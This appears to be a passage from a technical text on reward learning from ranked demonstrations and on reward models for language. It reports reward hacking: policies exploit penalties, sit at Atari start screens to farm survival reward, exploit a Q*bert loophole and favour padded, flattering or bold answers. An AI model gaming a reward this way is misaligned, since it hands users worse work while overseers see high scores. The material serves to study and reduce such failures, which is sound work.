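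They also tried two ways of keeping the policy in states the reward had been trained on. A penalty for visiting states unlike those in the training runs made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. In a preliminary test, they collected ten new runs from the current policy, used the true reward to label comparisons involving them, retrained, and repeated this 50 times. The learned reward still predicted comparisons well, but the policy was still poor. This is surprising, since such comparisons should quickly expose a spinning arm, and an earlier method that collected comparisons throughout training had succeeded on Atari games where T-REX failed.

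### When the simplest explanation is the right one

The same paper reports a success in HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed and the network received forward speed as an input. With 780 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward still had a higher return under that reward than the expert did. With 7,140, the two returns were about equal, and with 52,326, the expert's was more than four times as high. The policy trained on this last reward was poor, but this time the cause was reinforcement learning, and Tien and colleagues expect that more careful tuning would have fixed it. They attribute the success in learning the reward to the simplicity of the true reward.

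This is the best case for simplicity bias. To go beyond the best demonstration, the rover's program has to reject the reward that drops to zero above 3 m/s. A bias towards simple functions rules that reward out because it adds a jump that no data support. If the operator wants speed, and speed is an input, a program with this bias learns the right reward from a few runs and extends it correctly to 8 m/s. The same bias sent the spoon behind the patient's head, but it works here because the intended reward is linear in one of the inputs.

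A designer can sometimes make the intended goal simple by choosing the input features. The "scratched" input did this by turning a complicated combination into a single feature, and the hand-picked features in the 2025 rerun of T-REX may have helped for the same reason. But to choose such features, the designer must already know a good deal about what the reward should depend on.

When no explanation is clearly easier to learn, chance can determine which one the network learns. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had an agent carry a glass of water to a goal in a small grid world. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water indicates success just as well as the agent's position does. They trained the reward from five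 random starting points. Some agents learned the real goal and others learned the spurious one, so in a version with lava the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8.

Chen and colleagues then had the program choose which runs to compare, based on whose rank would be most informative about the network's weights. The average return rose to 17.7 and the standard deviation fell to 2.0. The statistical evidence across the six tasks is modest, and every method did badly on one of them. Still, the remedy is sensible because it looks for comparisons that would separate the two explanations.

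### Shortcuts in reward models for language

For language models, a *reward model* scores an answer to a prompt. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, give it an output layer that produces a single number, and train it with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers. They then train another language model to write answers with high scores. People often prefer more detailed answers, which are longer, so length is an easy feature that explains many of the comparisons.

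In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 80,000 comparisons. Its scores on a separate benchmark correlated with length at 0.533, but the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average. Including the prompt, they averaged 623 tokens (words or parts of words), against 707 for the rejected ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry loss itself tends to produce reward models that favor longer answers. The averages don't quite establish this, since a few very long rejected answers could produce the gap even if the longer answer was preferred in most comparisons.

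Their experiment on formatting is cleaner. They added falsely labelled pairs to 71,600 ordinary comparisons. In 0.7 per cent of the combined set, an answer in bold type beat an otherwise identical plain one, and in 1.4 per cent an answer laid out as a list did. The trained model gave the higher score to bold answers 89 per cent of the time and to lists 92.5 per cent of the time. Simplicity only partly explains this. The answers in each added pair differed only in format, so no other feature could account for the label, and about 500 such pairs were enough to teach the preference for bold.

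Length and format are shortcuts that researchers already suspected. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for others without a predefined list. They trained a language model to propose behaviours that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. To test a proposal, they had a model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, then checked whether both scores moved as expected. At best, about half of the proposals passed both tests.

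One reward model showed six suspicious patterns. Its scores rose with padding, polished vocabulary, repetition of the user's own details, material beyond the question, assertive wording, and numerical statements of confidence. Some of these are debatable. A numerical confidence level, for example, can be real information. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that even a rewording with the same meaning can reverse a reward model's choice.

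### What debiasing assumes and achieves

Li and colleagues' remedy needs a label b for each pair that records the shortcut, such as which answer is longer. It then maximises

I(predicted preference; answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Neither term is easy to compute. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss takes the place of the first. For the second, a small extra network tries to guess b from the reward model's internal signals, and training penalises the reward model when the guesses succeed.

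With this method, the correlation with length fell from 0.533 to only 0.468, though that was the lowest of the methods tested. The effect on the trained language model was more noticeable. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the original model, and it averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for a model trained with a popular uncorrected reward model. The correction worked almost completely for formatting, with bold answers winning 51 per cent of the time and lists 52 per cent. In a third test, many training answers began with "Yes, you are right." In the most heavily altered data, adding this phrase to the worse answers reduced the standard reward model's accuracy from 86.4 to 79.7 per cent and the corrected model's from 87.2 to 86.2 per cent.

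*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduces PRISM, a method that handles several shortcuts at once. PRISM measures each shortcut numerically, for example by counting characters, calculating the share of distinct words, or having another language model rate how much an answer flatters the user. Training then penalises any correlation between these numbers and the reward. The resulting model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. On RewardBench, a standard test, the model was right 87.8 per cent of the time, against 87.0 for the next best method in the comparison. On the hardest part of a second test, it was right only 46.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so removing the named shortcuts evidently did not leave a reliable measure of quality.

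Both methods require someone to name the shortcut in advance and need data in which the shortcut and the real goal sometimes diverge. The rover's data don't meet the second requirement, because brightness and speed are equal in all three runs. Any reward that rises steadily with speed therefore has a correlation of 1 with brightness, and a penalty on that correlation would also suppress the reward for speed and push the program towards a constant reward. In language, length and quality overlap only partly, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, and a correction for length can remove some of the credit for that extra content. Ye and colleagues even include ratings of creativity and helpfulness among the features they extract, and many users would want a reward to depend on those.

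He and colleagues add the missing comparisons instead. They rewrite the rejected answer in a pair to include one of the suspicious patterns and keep it labelled as rejected, so that the pattern no longer predicts the winner. This raised one reward model's accuracy from 70.2 to 78.7 per cent on a test of resistance to such shortcuts. But training the same model on an equal number of ordinary comparisons raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data. On a test of general ability, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2. The method doesn't need a list of shortcuts in advance, but a person or another model still has to decide which of the patterns it finds are unrelated to quality.

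### What a reward model inherits from its base

Unlike a small network trained from random weights, a reward model for language starts with what its pretrained base has learned, and this changes which explanations of the ranking are easy to learn. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on two families of open models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

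Christian and colleagues compared reward models using lists of words classified by psychologists. Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". The same split appears in the base models' probabilities for these words before any preference training. It also appears in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they checked, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and mostly grows with model size.

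To see whether training removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. On a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons made the gap small, but reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after the same amount of data. A pair of reward models from other developers differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

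One-word answers are an unusual test, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer ones. Ordinary comparisons between answers probably contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, so the ranking doesn't settle the question, much as the rover's runs don't settle the value of brightness. The base model's existing associations settle it instead, so a developer who chooses a base model for its performance also gets those associations.

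## What do regularisation and training details add?

Multiplying reward A or B by ten lowers its Bradley–Terry loss, as it does for any linear reward that reproduces the whole ranking. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it at finite weights, so no reward has the lowest loss. The optimiser, the penalties and the stopping rule therefore determine how large the weights get and, more importantly, their proportions.

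### Where the weights go when nothing stops them

For each ranked pair, let x = Φ(better) − Φ(worse). The pair's loss is log(1 + exp(−w · x)), the same as in ordinary two-class classification. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what plain gradient descent does with this loss when some weights get every pair right. After t steps the weights are

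w(t) = ŵ · log t + remainder

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets, and ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. This is the *maximum-margin* direction. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the narrowest gap between ranked runs as wide as possible.

Training favours a wide margin, even though the loss doesn't explicitly require one, because a pair's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as its gap grows. Late in training, only the pairs with the narrowest gaps still have much influence. A preference that comes from the optimiser rather than a stated penalty is called *implicit bias*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this preference to the one in linear regression for the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

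Any weights with a positive sum in r = w₁v + w₂b reproduce the rover's ranking. Neighbouring runs differ by 10 in both speed and brightness, so the shortest weight vector that separates their rewards by 1 is (0.05, 0.05), and gradient descent eventually gives speed and brightness equal weight.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction can take a very long time. In this example, every comparison pushes both weights equally, so training never changes the difference between them. If they start at 0.5 and −0.5, the difference stays at 1, and the weights become nearly equal in relative terms only when their sum is much larger than that. With a step size of 0.0025, they are about 1.19 and 0.19 after a million steps, and they come within 10 per cent of each other after about 10⁹¹ steps. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log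 t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Random starting weights can therefore still affect the reward long after the loss looks negligible.

T-REX and D-REX use a different optimiser, Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam also widens the margin, but relative to the largest weight instead of the length of the whole weight vector. Their proof leaves out a tiny constant that practical versions of Adam include. With the constant, Adam eventually converges to the same direction as gradient descent, though they argue that real training seldom runs long enough to get there.

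They also assume that every step uses all the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) showed that with one example per step, the direction depends on the dataset and sometimes matches that of gradient descent. T-REX's robot networks trained on batches of 64 pairs, which is neither case. These theorems also concern linear rewards. Soudry and colleagues extend theirs to deep networks only under strong conditions, such as training a single layer. For T-REX's networks, the theory suggests what sort of bias to expect but does not predict the reward.

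### Small weights, but in which units?

Designers can also explicitly favour small weights by adding a penalty to the loss. An *L2 penalty* adds λ(w₁² + w₂²), and an *L1 penalty* adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂|). With either one, the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights, because beyond some point larger weights increase the penalty more than they reduce the rest of the loss.

For the rover, L2 favours equal weights. The vectors (0.05, 0.05) and (0.1, 0) produce the same gap, but the first has a sum of squares of 0.005, half that of the second. The L1 penalty is the same for both, and for every split in between, because the absolute values always add up to 0.1.

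The choice of units also matters for these penalties, as it did for the credit under gradient descent. Suppose the rover's log records the same three brightness levels as 10, 20 and 30. The table shows how much of the gap between neighbouring runs brightness accounts for under each preference.

| Preference | Recorded as 1, 2, 3 | Recorded as 10, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 norm (gradient descent) | Same as speed | 100 times as much as speed |
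| Smallest L1 norm | Any share | All of it |
| Smallest maximum weight (full-batch Adam) | Same as speed | 10 times as much as speed |

As before, the credit under L2 grows with the square of the change in units. Under L1, a weight of 0.01 on brightness now has the same effect as a weight of 0.1 on speed, so L1 puts no weight on speed and the reward gives the rover no incentive to drive. A preference for small weights selects different rewards depending on the units, so it is not a neutral preference for simplicity.

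The usual remedy is to rescale the features first, which can be done in several ways. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted L1-penalised models to four datasets with two common methods of rescaling. On one dataset, the five features with the largest weights under one method all had zero weight under the other.

*Standardising*, which divides each feature by its standard deviation, gives speed and brightness equal credit again. But it assumes that a typical variation in each feature is worth the same. Suppose the headlights had been at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 during the three runs. After standardising, L2 would give 0.1 of brightness the same reward as 1 m/s of speed. If the headlights go up to 8, turning them up fully from 2.2 would earn over eleven times as much reward as accelerating from 3 m/s to 8 m/s. Without standardising,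 speed would have received almost all the credit.

Penalties also shrink the weights of rare events more than those of common ones. Larsson and Wallin derive formulas for this in regression on numerical targets with uncorrelated features. With 1,000 noise-free examples, a penalty of 10 and a true weight of 1, L1 and L2 both leave a weight of about 0.96 on a binary feature that is present in half the examples. If the feature is present in 1 per cent, L2 leaves 0.50 and L1 leaves 0. Rescaling can remove this effect but makes the estimates noisier. The formulas don't cover comparisons, but the trade-off between fit and penalty is similar. A penalised reward may well understate how bad a collision is if the demonstrators mostly avoided collisions, and a faster rover would have more of them.

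### Stopping before the weights have grown

Early stopping has an effect similar to an L2 penalty. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights at each stopping time with the weights at a matching L2 strength. The ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. The directions can still differ substantially, since 45 degrees is the angle between weighting speed and brightness equally and weighting speed alone.

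Stopping early helps most when the labels contain mistakes, as T-REX's snippet labels do. Wu and colleagues study noisy labels when there are more features than examples. They find that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow if training stops at the right time. If training continues indefinitely, the probabilities stay wrong and the loss on new data grows without limit. The right time depends on the true weights, which designers don't know, so they have to watch the results on held-out data.

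Validation loss can be misleading. In an image-classification experiment by Soudry and colleagues, it rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The weights kept growing, so the model assigned higher probability to its remaining wrong answers. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the error rate.

For its Atari rewards, D-REX held out a fifth of 40,000 snippet pairs and stopped training when six successive checks, 1,000 updates apart, showed no improvement. The held-out snippets came from the same pool of runs as the training snippets, so this rule can detect overfitting only within the demonstrated range.

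### Minor settings in T-REX and D-REX

Several other choices in these two methods also affect the extrapolation, although the papers give most of them only a sentence or two.

Requiring the better run's snippet to start no earlier than the worse run's favours rewards that rise with progress. If both runs have the same length and the program draws starting times uniformly, the worse snippet starts halfway through on average and the better one three quarters of the way through. Anything that increases with time therefore helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to quality. In Brown and colleagues' D-REX experiments on Enduro, the screen with the highest predicted reward shows the lighting change as the car enters a new section of the track, which could be a sign of good driving or just of a late frame. The rule suits games where better players get further, but it suits Pong poorly because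 the best players finish early.

Masking on-screen indicators makes the learned reward depend on the rest of the game scene. Besides the score and the number of lives, Brown and colleagues masked the number of remaining enemies in Beam Rider, the car's race position in Enduro, the oxygen meter in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. Someone who knew each game therefore chose which explanations of the ranking to rule out.

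Both methods learn a reward that depends only on the state, so it doesn't reflect the effort behind a movement unless that effort shows in the state. In the T-REX robot experiments, the fixed penalty for large joint forces accounted for effort and favoured gentler movement. How strongly it does so depends on the scale of the learned reward, which the ranking doesn't determine. Suppose the rover's learned reward is v and the designer subtracts v²/8 for motor effort. The total is reward B, with a best speed of 4 m/s. If training had produced 2v, which fits the ranking equally well, the best speed would be 8 m/s. T-REX divided each network's output by its standard deviation before averaging, so the spread of the predictions determined how much progress counted relative to effort.

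The sigmoid in the Atari experiments limits what a policy can gain from extreme states. Under reward A, a step at 8 m/s is worth 8 and a step at 3 m/s is worth 3. After the sigmoid, they are worth 0.9997 and 0.953. A step at 8 m/s is then worth only about 5 per cent more, so a rover that crashed slightly sooner at that speed would do better at 3 m/s. The sigmoid can also reverse the order of two runs. Under A, five steps at 1 m/s and five at 8 m/s return 45, more than the 40 from ten steps at 4 m/s, but after the sigmoid they return 8.7, less than the 9.8 from the steps at 4 m/s.

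Since every squashed reward is positive, each extra step the agent survives adds to its total reward. Brown and colleagues checked how much of D-REX's success this could explain by training the same kind of agent with a constant reward of 1 per step.

| Game | Best demonstration | Constant reward | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
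| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the constant reward beat the best demonstration and reached about three quarters of D-REX's score. In those games, much of the improvement over the demonstrator needs no learned reward at all. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence for D-REX, because an agent can prolong both games indefinitely by doing nothing. (D-REX also included a few runs of doing nothing, ranked last, to discourage this.)

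For the robot tasks, D-REX trained its reward networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and acts much like an L2 penalty. This favours gentler slopes and spreads credit across inputs that vary together. But D-REX then normalised the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, which undoes any overall shrinkage, so the lasting effect of weight decay is probably on how the network divides credit among inputs. Subtracting the mean also removes the automatic survival bonus that the sigmoid creates in the games.

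### Limiting how far a policy follows the reward

A designer can also leave the reward alone and restrict the policy. When engineers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually keep a copy of the starting model, called the reference, and penalise departures from it. The policy π then maximises the average of

r(y) − η · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

over its answers y. The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/η).

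For example, suppose a rover picks one speed per run, scored by A, and the reference policy picks 3 m/s a third of the time and 8 m/s once in a million runs. With η = 1, the best policy picks 8 about 2,200 times less often than 3. With η = 0.1, it practically never picks 3 over 8. The reward is the same in both cases and is highest at 8 m/s. The KL penalty determines how much the policy acts on the extrapolation, and it limits the effect of a correct extrapolation as much as that of a wrong one. If the reference never drives at 8 m/s, the policy won't either, whatever the value of η.

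The KL penalty can also fail when the reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows, according to a 2024 result cited in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). A policy can then raise its average reward by occasionally producing an answer with a hugely overestimated score, while adding very little to the KL divergence. A bounded reward prevents this, because a rare answer can add only a little to the average.

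### Bounded rewards for language models

Fu and colleagues' own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses a sigmoid as T-REX did, but first subtracts the reward of an answer from the reference model:

r_PAR = sigmoid( r(answer) − r(reference answer) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. The subtraction matters for extrapolation. If the rover's reference is its best demonstration, at 3 m/s, a speed of 3 m/s scores 0.5 and 8 m/s scores 0.993, so going faster still brings a substantial gain, whereas T-REX's plain sigmoid already gave 0.953 at 3 m/s. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, centred versions consistently produced better answers than uncentred ones.

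They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with a reward model that was right on about 70 per cent of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the data. An unchanged model would score 50.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
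| L2 term in the reward model's training | 0.0 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | 0.03 |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running extremes | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

The untreated reward kept rising during training while the answers got worse. The L2 term did not help, perhaps because a smaller reward can still grow without limit. Clipping imposes limits, but they move with the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores. However, the method that uses running extremes worked even though those extremes also move, so boundedness alone doesn't explain the results.

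The KL penalty in this comparison was very weak (coefficient 0.005), so the untreated reward may look worse than it would with a stronger penalty. In separate runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward and improved the answers. Capping the reward at a fixed value had a similar effect.

On a second dataset, PPO with the untreated reward eventually failed on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base, both versions improved steadily. Two of the researchers also judged 200 of PAR's answers. One preferred them to the reference answers 70.0 per cent of the time and the other 71.5 per cent, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 per cent.

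Part of PAR's benefit probably comes from making the critic easier to train, which has little to do with extrapolation. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to predict returns, and very large rewards make those returns hard to predict. On Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, the learned reward eventually collapsed along with the quality of the answers, which suggests the optimisation broke down. PAR also made less difference with an algorithm that has no critic. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

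For a given prompt and reference answer, PAR's sigmoid preserves the reward model's ranking of answers. If the reward model scores padded answers higher, so does PAR, but once an answer scores well above the reference, further padding adds almost no reward.

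## What does ranking by added noise assume about improvement?

D-REX ranks runs without an operator, who would usually have some idea of what makes one run better than another. It takes unranked demonstrations, deliberately makes a policy worse by adding random actions, and ranks the resulting runs by the amount of randomness. The learned reward therefore favors or penalizes whatever changes as the policy becomes more random, whether or not the demonstrator cared about it.

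### From a clone to a ranking

Brown and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a policy from ten mediocre games for each Atari title and a run of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot. The cloned policy usually performs about as well as the average demonstration.

The program then runs the clone at several noise levels. At level ε, it takes the clone's chosen action with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random action with probability ε. The robot experiments used 20 levels from 0 to 0.95, with five runs per level. The Atari experiments used levels of 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 runs per level.

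Next, the program ranks every run above all runs with more noise and leaves runs at the same level uncompared. A single recorded run can yield thousands of comparisons. For the robots, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of noisy runs whose levels differed by less than 0.3, because the noisier run can easily be the better one when the levels are close. The remaining steps of D-REX are the same as in T-REX.

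Apart from a few lucky runs, all the ranked behaviour is at or below the demonstrator's level, and it gets worse only by becoming more random. The learned reward extends this trend in the opposite direction, past the clone, so it rates behaviour as better the further it is from random.

Brown and colleagues give a reason to expect ranking by added noise to work. Features that become more common with noise are probably bad, features that become rarer are probably good, and features whose frequency doesn't change probably don't matter. Ranking by date, as in some of the T-REX experiments, relies on a similar assumption about features that change with practice.

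### What the noise theory proves

The theory behind D-REX assumes a finite set A of actions, exactly one of them optimal in each state. The clone picks the optimal action with a fixed probability β. With noise ε, the probability of a suboptimal action is

p(ε) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε · (|A| − 1)/|A|

The first term covers the clone's own mistakes, and the second covers random actions that aren't optimal. Each unit of noise adds β − 1/|A| to p, so noise makes mistakes more common only if β is greater than 1/|A|, the probability that a random action is optimal.

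The paper then treats |A| as large, which simplifies the formula to 1 − β(1 − ε). This version rises with noise for any positive β, so the condition disappears. But the condition matters when there are few actions. In a game with four actions, random play makes mistakes in 75 per cent of moves. Adding noise therefore worsens a clone that makes mistakes in 50 per cent of its moves, but improves one that makes them in 80 per cent.

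D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random play, but this does not guarantee that β exceeds 1/|A|. A player who rarely finds the best move can still beat a random one by never making the fatal move. In that case, adding noise reduces the number of mistakes but lowers the score.

Counting mistakes is therefore not enough to establish the ranking, which concerns returns. In long runs the number of mistakes stays close to its average, so two well-separated noise levels will almost always differ in mistakes as the formula predicts. The paper's main text goes further and states that the return falls at every step up in noise, with high probability. The appendix supports this with a bound for runs of T steps:

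J(clone with noise ε) ≤ J(optimal policy) + T² · (1 − β(1 − ε))

The bound comes from earlier work on imitation in which J is a cost. There, it limits how much damage the mistakes can do. The limit rises with noise, but the actual damage may not. If J is the return, as in the rest of the D-REX paper, the inequality is trivially true because no policy has a higher return than the optimal one.

The measurements are better evidence. Brown and colleagues plotted average return against noise for two robots and seven Atari games, and the return fell almost steadily from about the demonstrator's level to that of random play. The exception was that a clone without noise often got stuck in most of the Atari games. In Breakout, for instance, the player has to release a new ball after missing one, and a deterministic clone may never press the button. A little noise gets the game going again, which is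 why the lowest noise level for Atari was 2 per cent rather than zero.

### How a habit becomes a goal

Even if the return falls steadily with noise, the learned reward can be wrong, because noise changes many things at once. Suppose the rover's demonstrator drives at 3 m/s and habitually keeps half a metre to the left of the track's centre, for no particular reason. The clone copies both. A random policy averages 0.5 m/s and has no preference for either side. Suppose also that both features change in proportion to the noise:

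speed = 3 − 2.5ε  
leftward offset = 0.5 − 0.5ε

Any two noise levels then differ by a multiple of (2.5, 0.5). The whole ranking therefore gives only one constraint on a linear reward, 5w₁ + w₂ > 0, however many levels and runs the program uses. Here w₁ is the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on leftward offset. Weights of 1 and −4, which would suit an operator who strongly prefers the centre, satisfy this constraint. But the smallest weights that separate the runs are both positive and in the ratio 5 to 1, which makes a metre to the left worth as much as an extra 0.2 m/s. Since the reward is linear, the best policy under these weights drives at full speed along the left edge of the track.

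Standardising the features makes the habit more important. The offset varies a fifth as much as the speed across the noisy runs, so after standardising, a metre of offset has five times the weight of 1 m/s of speed. Moving from half a metre to two metres left of the centre then earns 7.5 points, more than the 5 points for accelerating from 3 to 8 m/s.

A human judge could correct this by ranking a run down the centre above an equally fast one to the left. D-REX can't generate that comparison because its noise always removes the speed and the habit together.

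The same mechanism can assign positive reward to harmful behavior. A random rover barely moves, so it rarely hits anything, while the clone, driving at 3 m/s, sometimes clips a post. Collisions and speed therefore both decrease as noise increases, and the smallest weights that fit the ranking include a positive weight on collisions. Brown and colleagues' rule that features of less noisy runs are probably good works only if the demonstrator does better than a random policy on every feature that matters, or if speed and the other real goals dominate enough to make the errors harmless.

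### Eight tasks out of nine

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks tested. The table compares it with the clone and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The D-REX figures are averages over 20 runs from the best of three training seeds.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
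|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 801.0 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1,122.5 |

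The HalfCheetah result is the most encouraging. The clone scored below zero, well short of the single demonstration, yet the reward learned from the noisy runs produced a policy that scored five times as much as the demonstration. Evidently, the clone doesn't have to perform well for its decline under added noise to be informative.

The Hopper result is less convincing because GAIL, which is trained only to imitate, scored higher than D-REX and more than twice as high as the best demonstration. Exceeding the demonstrator on this task therefore does not require a ranking. D-REX's Hopper scores also had a standard deviation of 1,574. The Q*bert score comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

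D-REX was also fairly reliable within each game. Its worst score was better than the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven games, for example 2,916 against 900 in Beam Rider. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost at least one game 21–0 and the demonstrator never lost by more than five points.

In Pong, the policy finished 18 points below the clone, inside the range that the ranking covered, so this was not a case of a reward that was accurate up to the frontier and failed beyond it. It looks more like the reward misidentification in the Reacher and Feeding tasks. When Brown and colleagues examined which parts of the Pong screen affected the learned reward, they found the ball and the paddles, but also some artefacts outside the playing field.

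In other games, the learned reward seems sensible. The Seaquest screen with the highest predicted reward shows the submarine with no threat nearby, and the one with the lowest shows it one frame before a shark hits it. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward shows most of the aliens destroyed and the player's barriers intact. Random play causes more collisions and destroys fewer aliens, so in these respects the noisier runs are in fact worse.

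Random play also tends to end a game sooner, so survival is another explanation of the ranking. The comparison with a constant reward showed that rewarding survival alone works fairly well in some games but achieves almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, so in those two games the reward learned from the noise ranking must reflect something else.

The noisy runs contained no examples of doing nothing, because neither a clone nor a random policy sits still for long, so ranking them could not train the reward to penalize it. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount for each step of staying alive, and PPO sometimes learned to collect these amounts almost indefinitely by waiting at the start screen. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added four 500-step runs in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below all the others. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge of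 the task, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very dangerous situations.

### How much worse is a little noise?

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores their sizes. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object to this. Take three runs with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The part of the loss that depends on the middle return is

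log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

Raising r₂ increases the first term and reduces the second. The two effects balance when the gaps are equal, so

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2

This result does not depend on the noise levels. A noisy run gets a return halfway between those of a clean run and a random one, whether it has 1 per cent noise or 50 per cent.

This can distort the slope of the reward at the frontier. Suppose the rover averages 3.0 m/s without noise, 2.8 with 25 per cent noise and 0.5 with 100 per cent, and that the operator values only speed. Placing the middle return halfway between the other two makes the last 0.2 m/s worth as much as the 2.3 m/s before it. A network that fits these returns rises more than eleven times as steeply between 2.8 and 3.0 m/s as it does between 0.5 and 2.8, and a ReLU network may continue that steeper slope at higher speeds. The reward would still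 correctly increase with speed, but it could outweigh a penalty for effort that the designer subtracts.

The problem is smaller in practice than the theorem implies. The theorem lets the middle return vary freely, but a network has to compute returns from states, and runs with 0 and 1 per cent noise contain almost the same states. D-REX also uses roughly evenly spaced noise levels, and in the robot tasks it would have discarded the comparison between 0 and 1 per cent. The more realistic concern is that equal increases in noise don't produce equal drops in performance.

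Chen and colleagues measured this for five Atari games and five robot tasks, with policies from three reinforcement learning algorithms. In most cases the decline followed an S-shaped curve, which they describe with a sigmoid:

σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

The sigmoid's four parameters set its height, steepness and position. The average R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for the relationship attributed to D-REX. The sigmoid's four adjustable parameters give it an advantage in this comparison. The measurements also came from well-trained policies, and the performance of a clone of a poor demonstrator may decline differently as noise is added.

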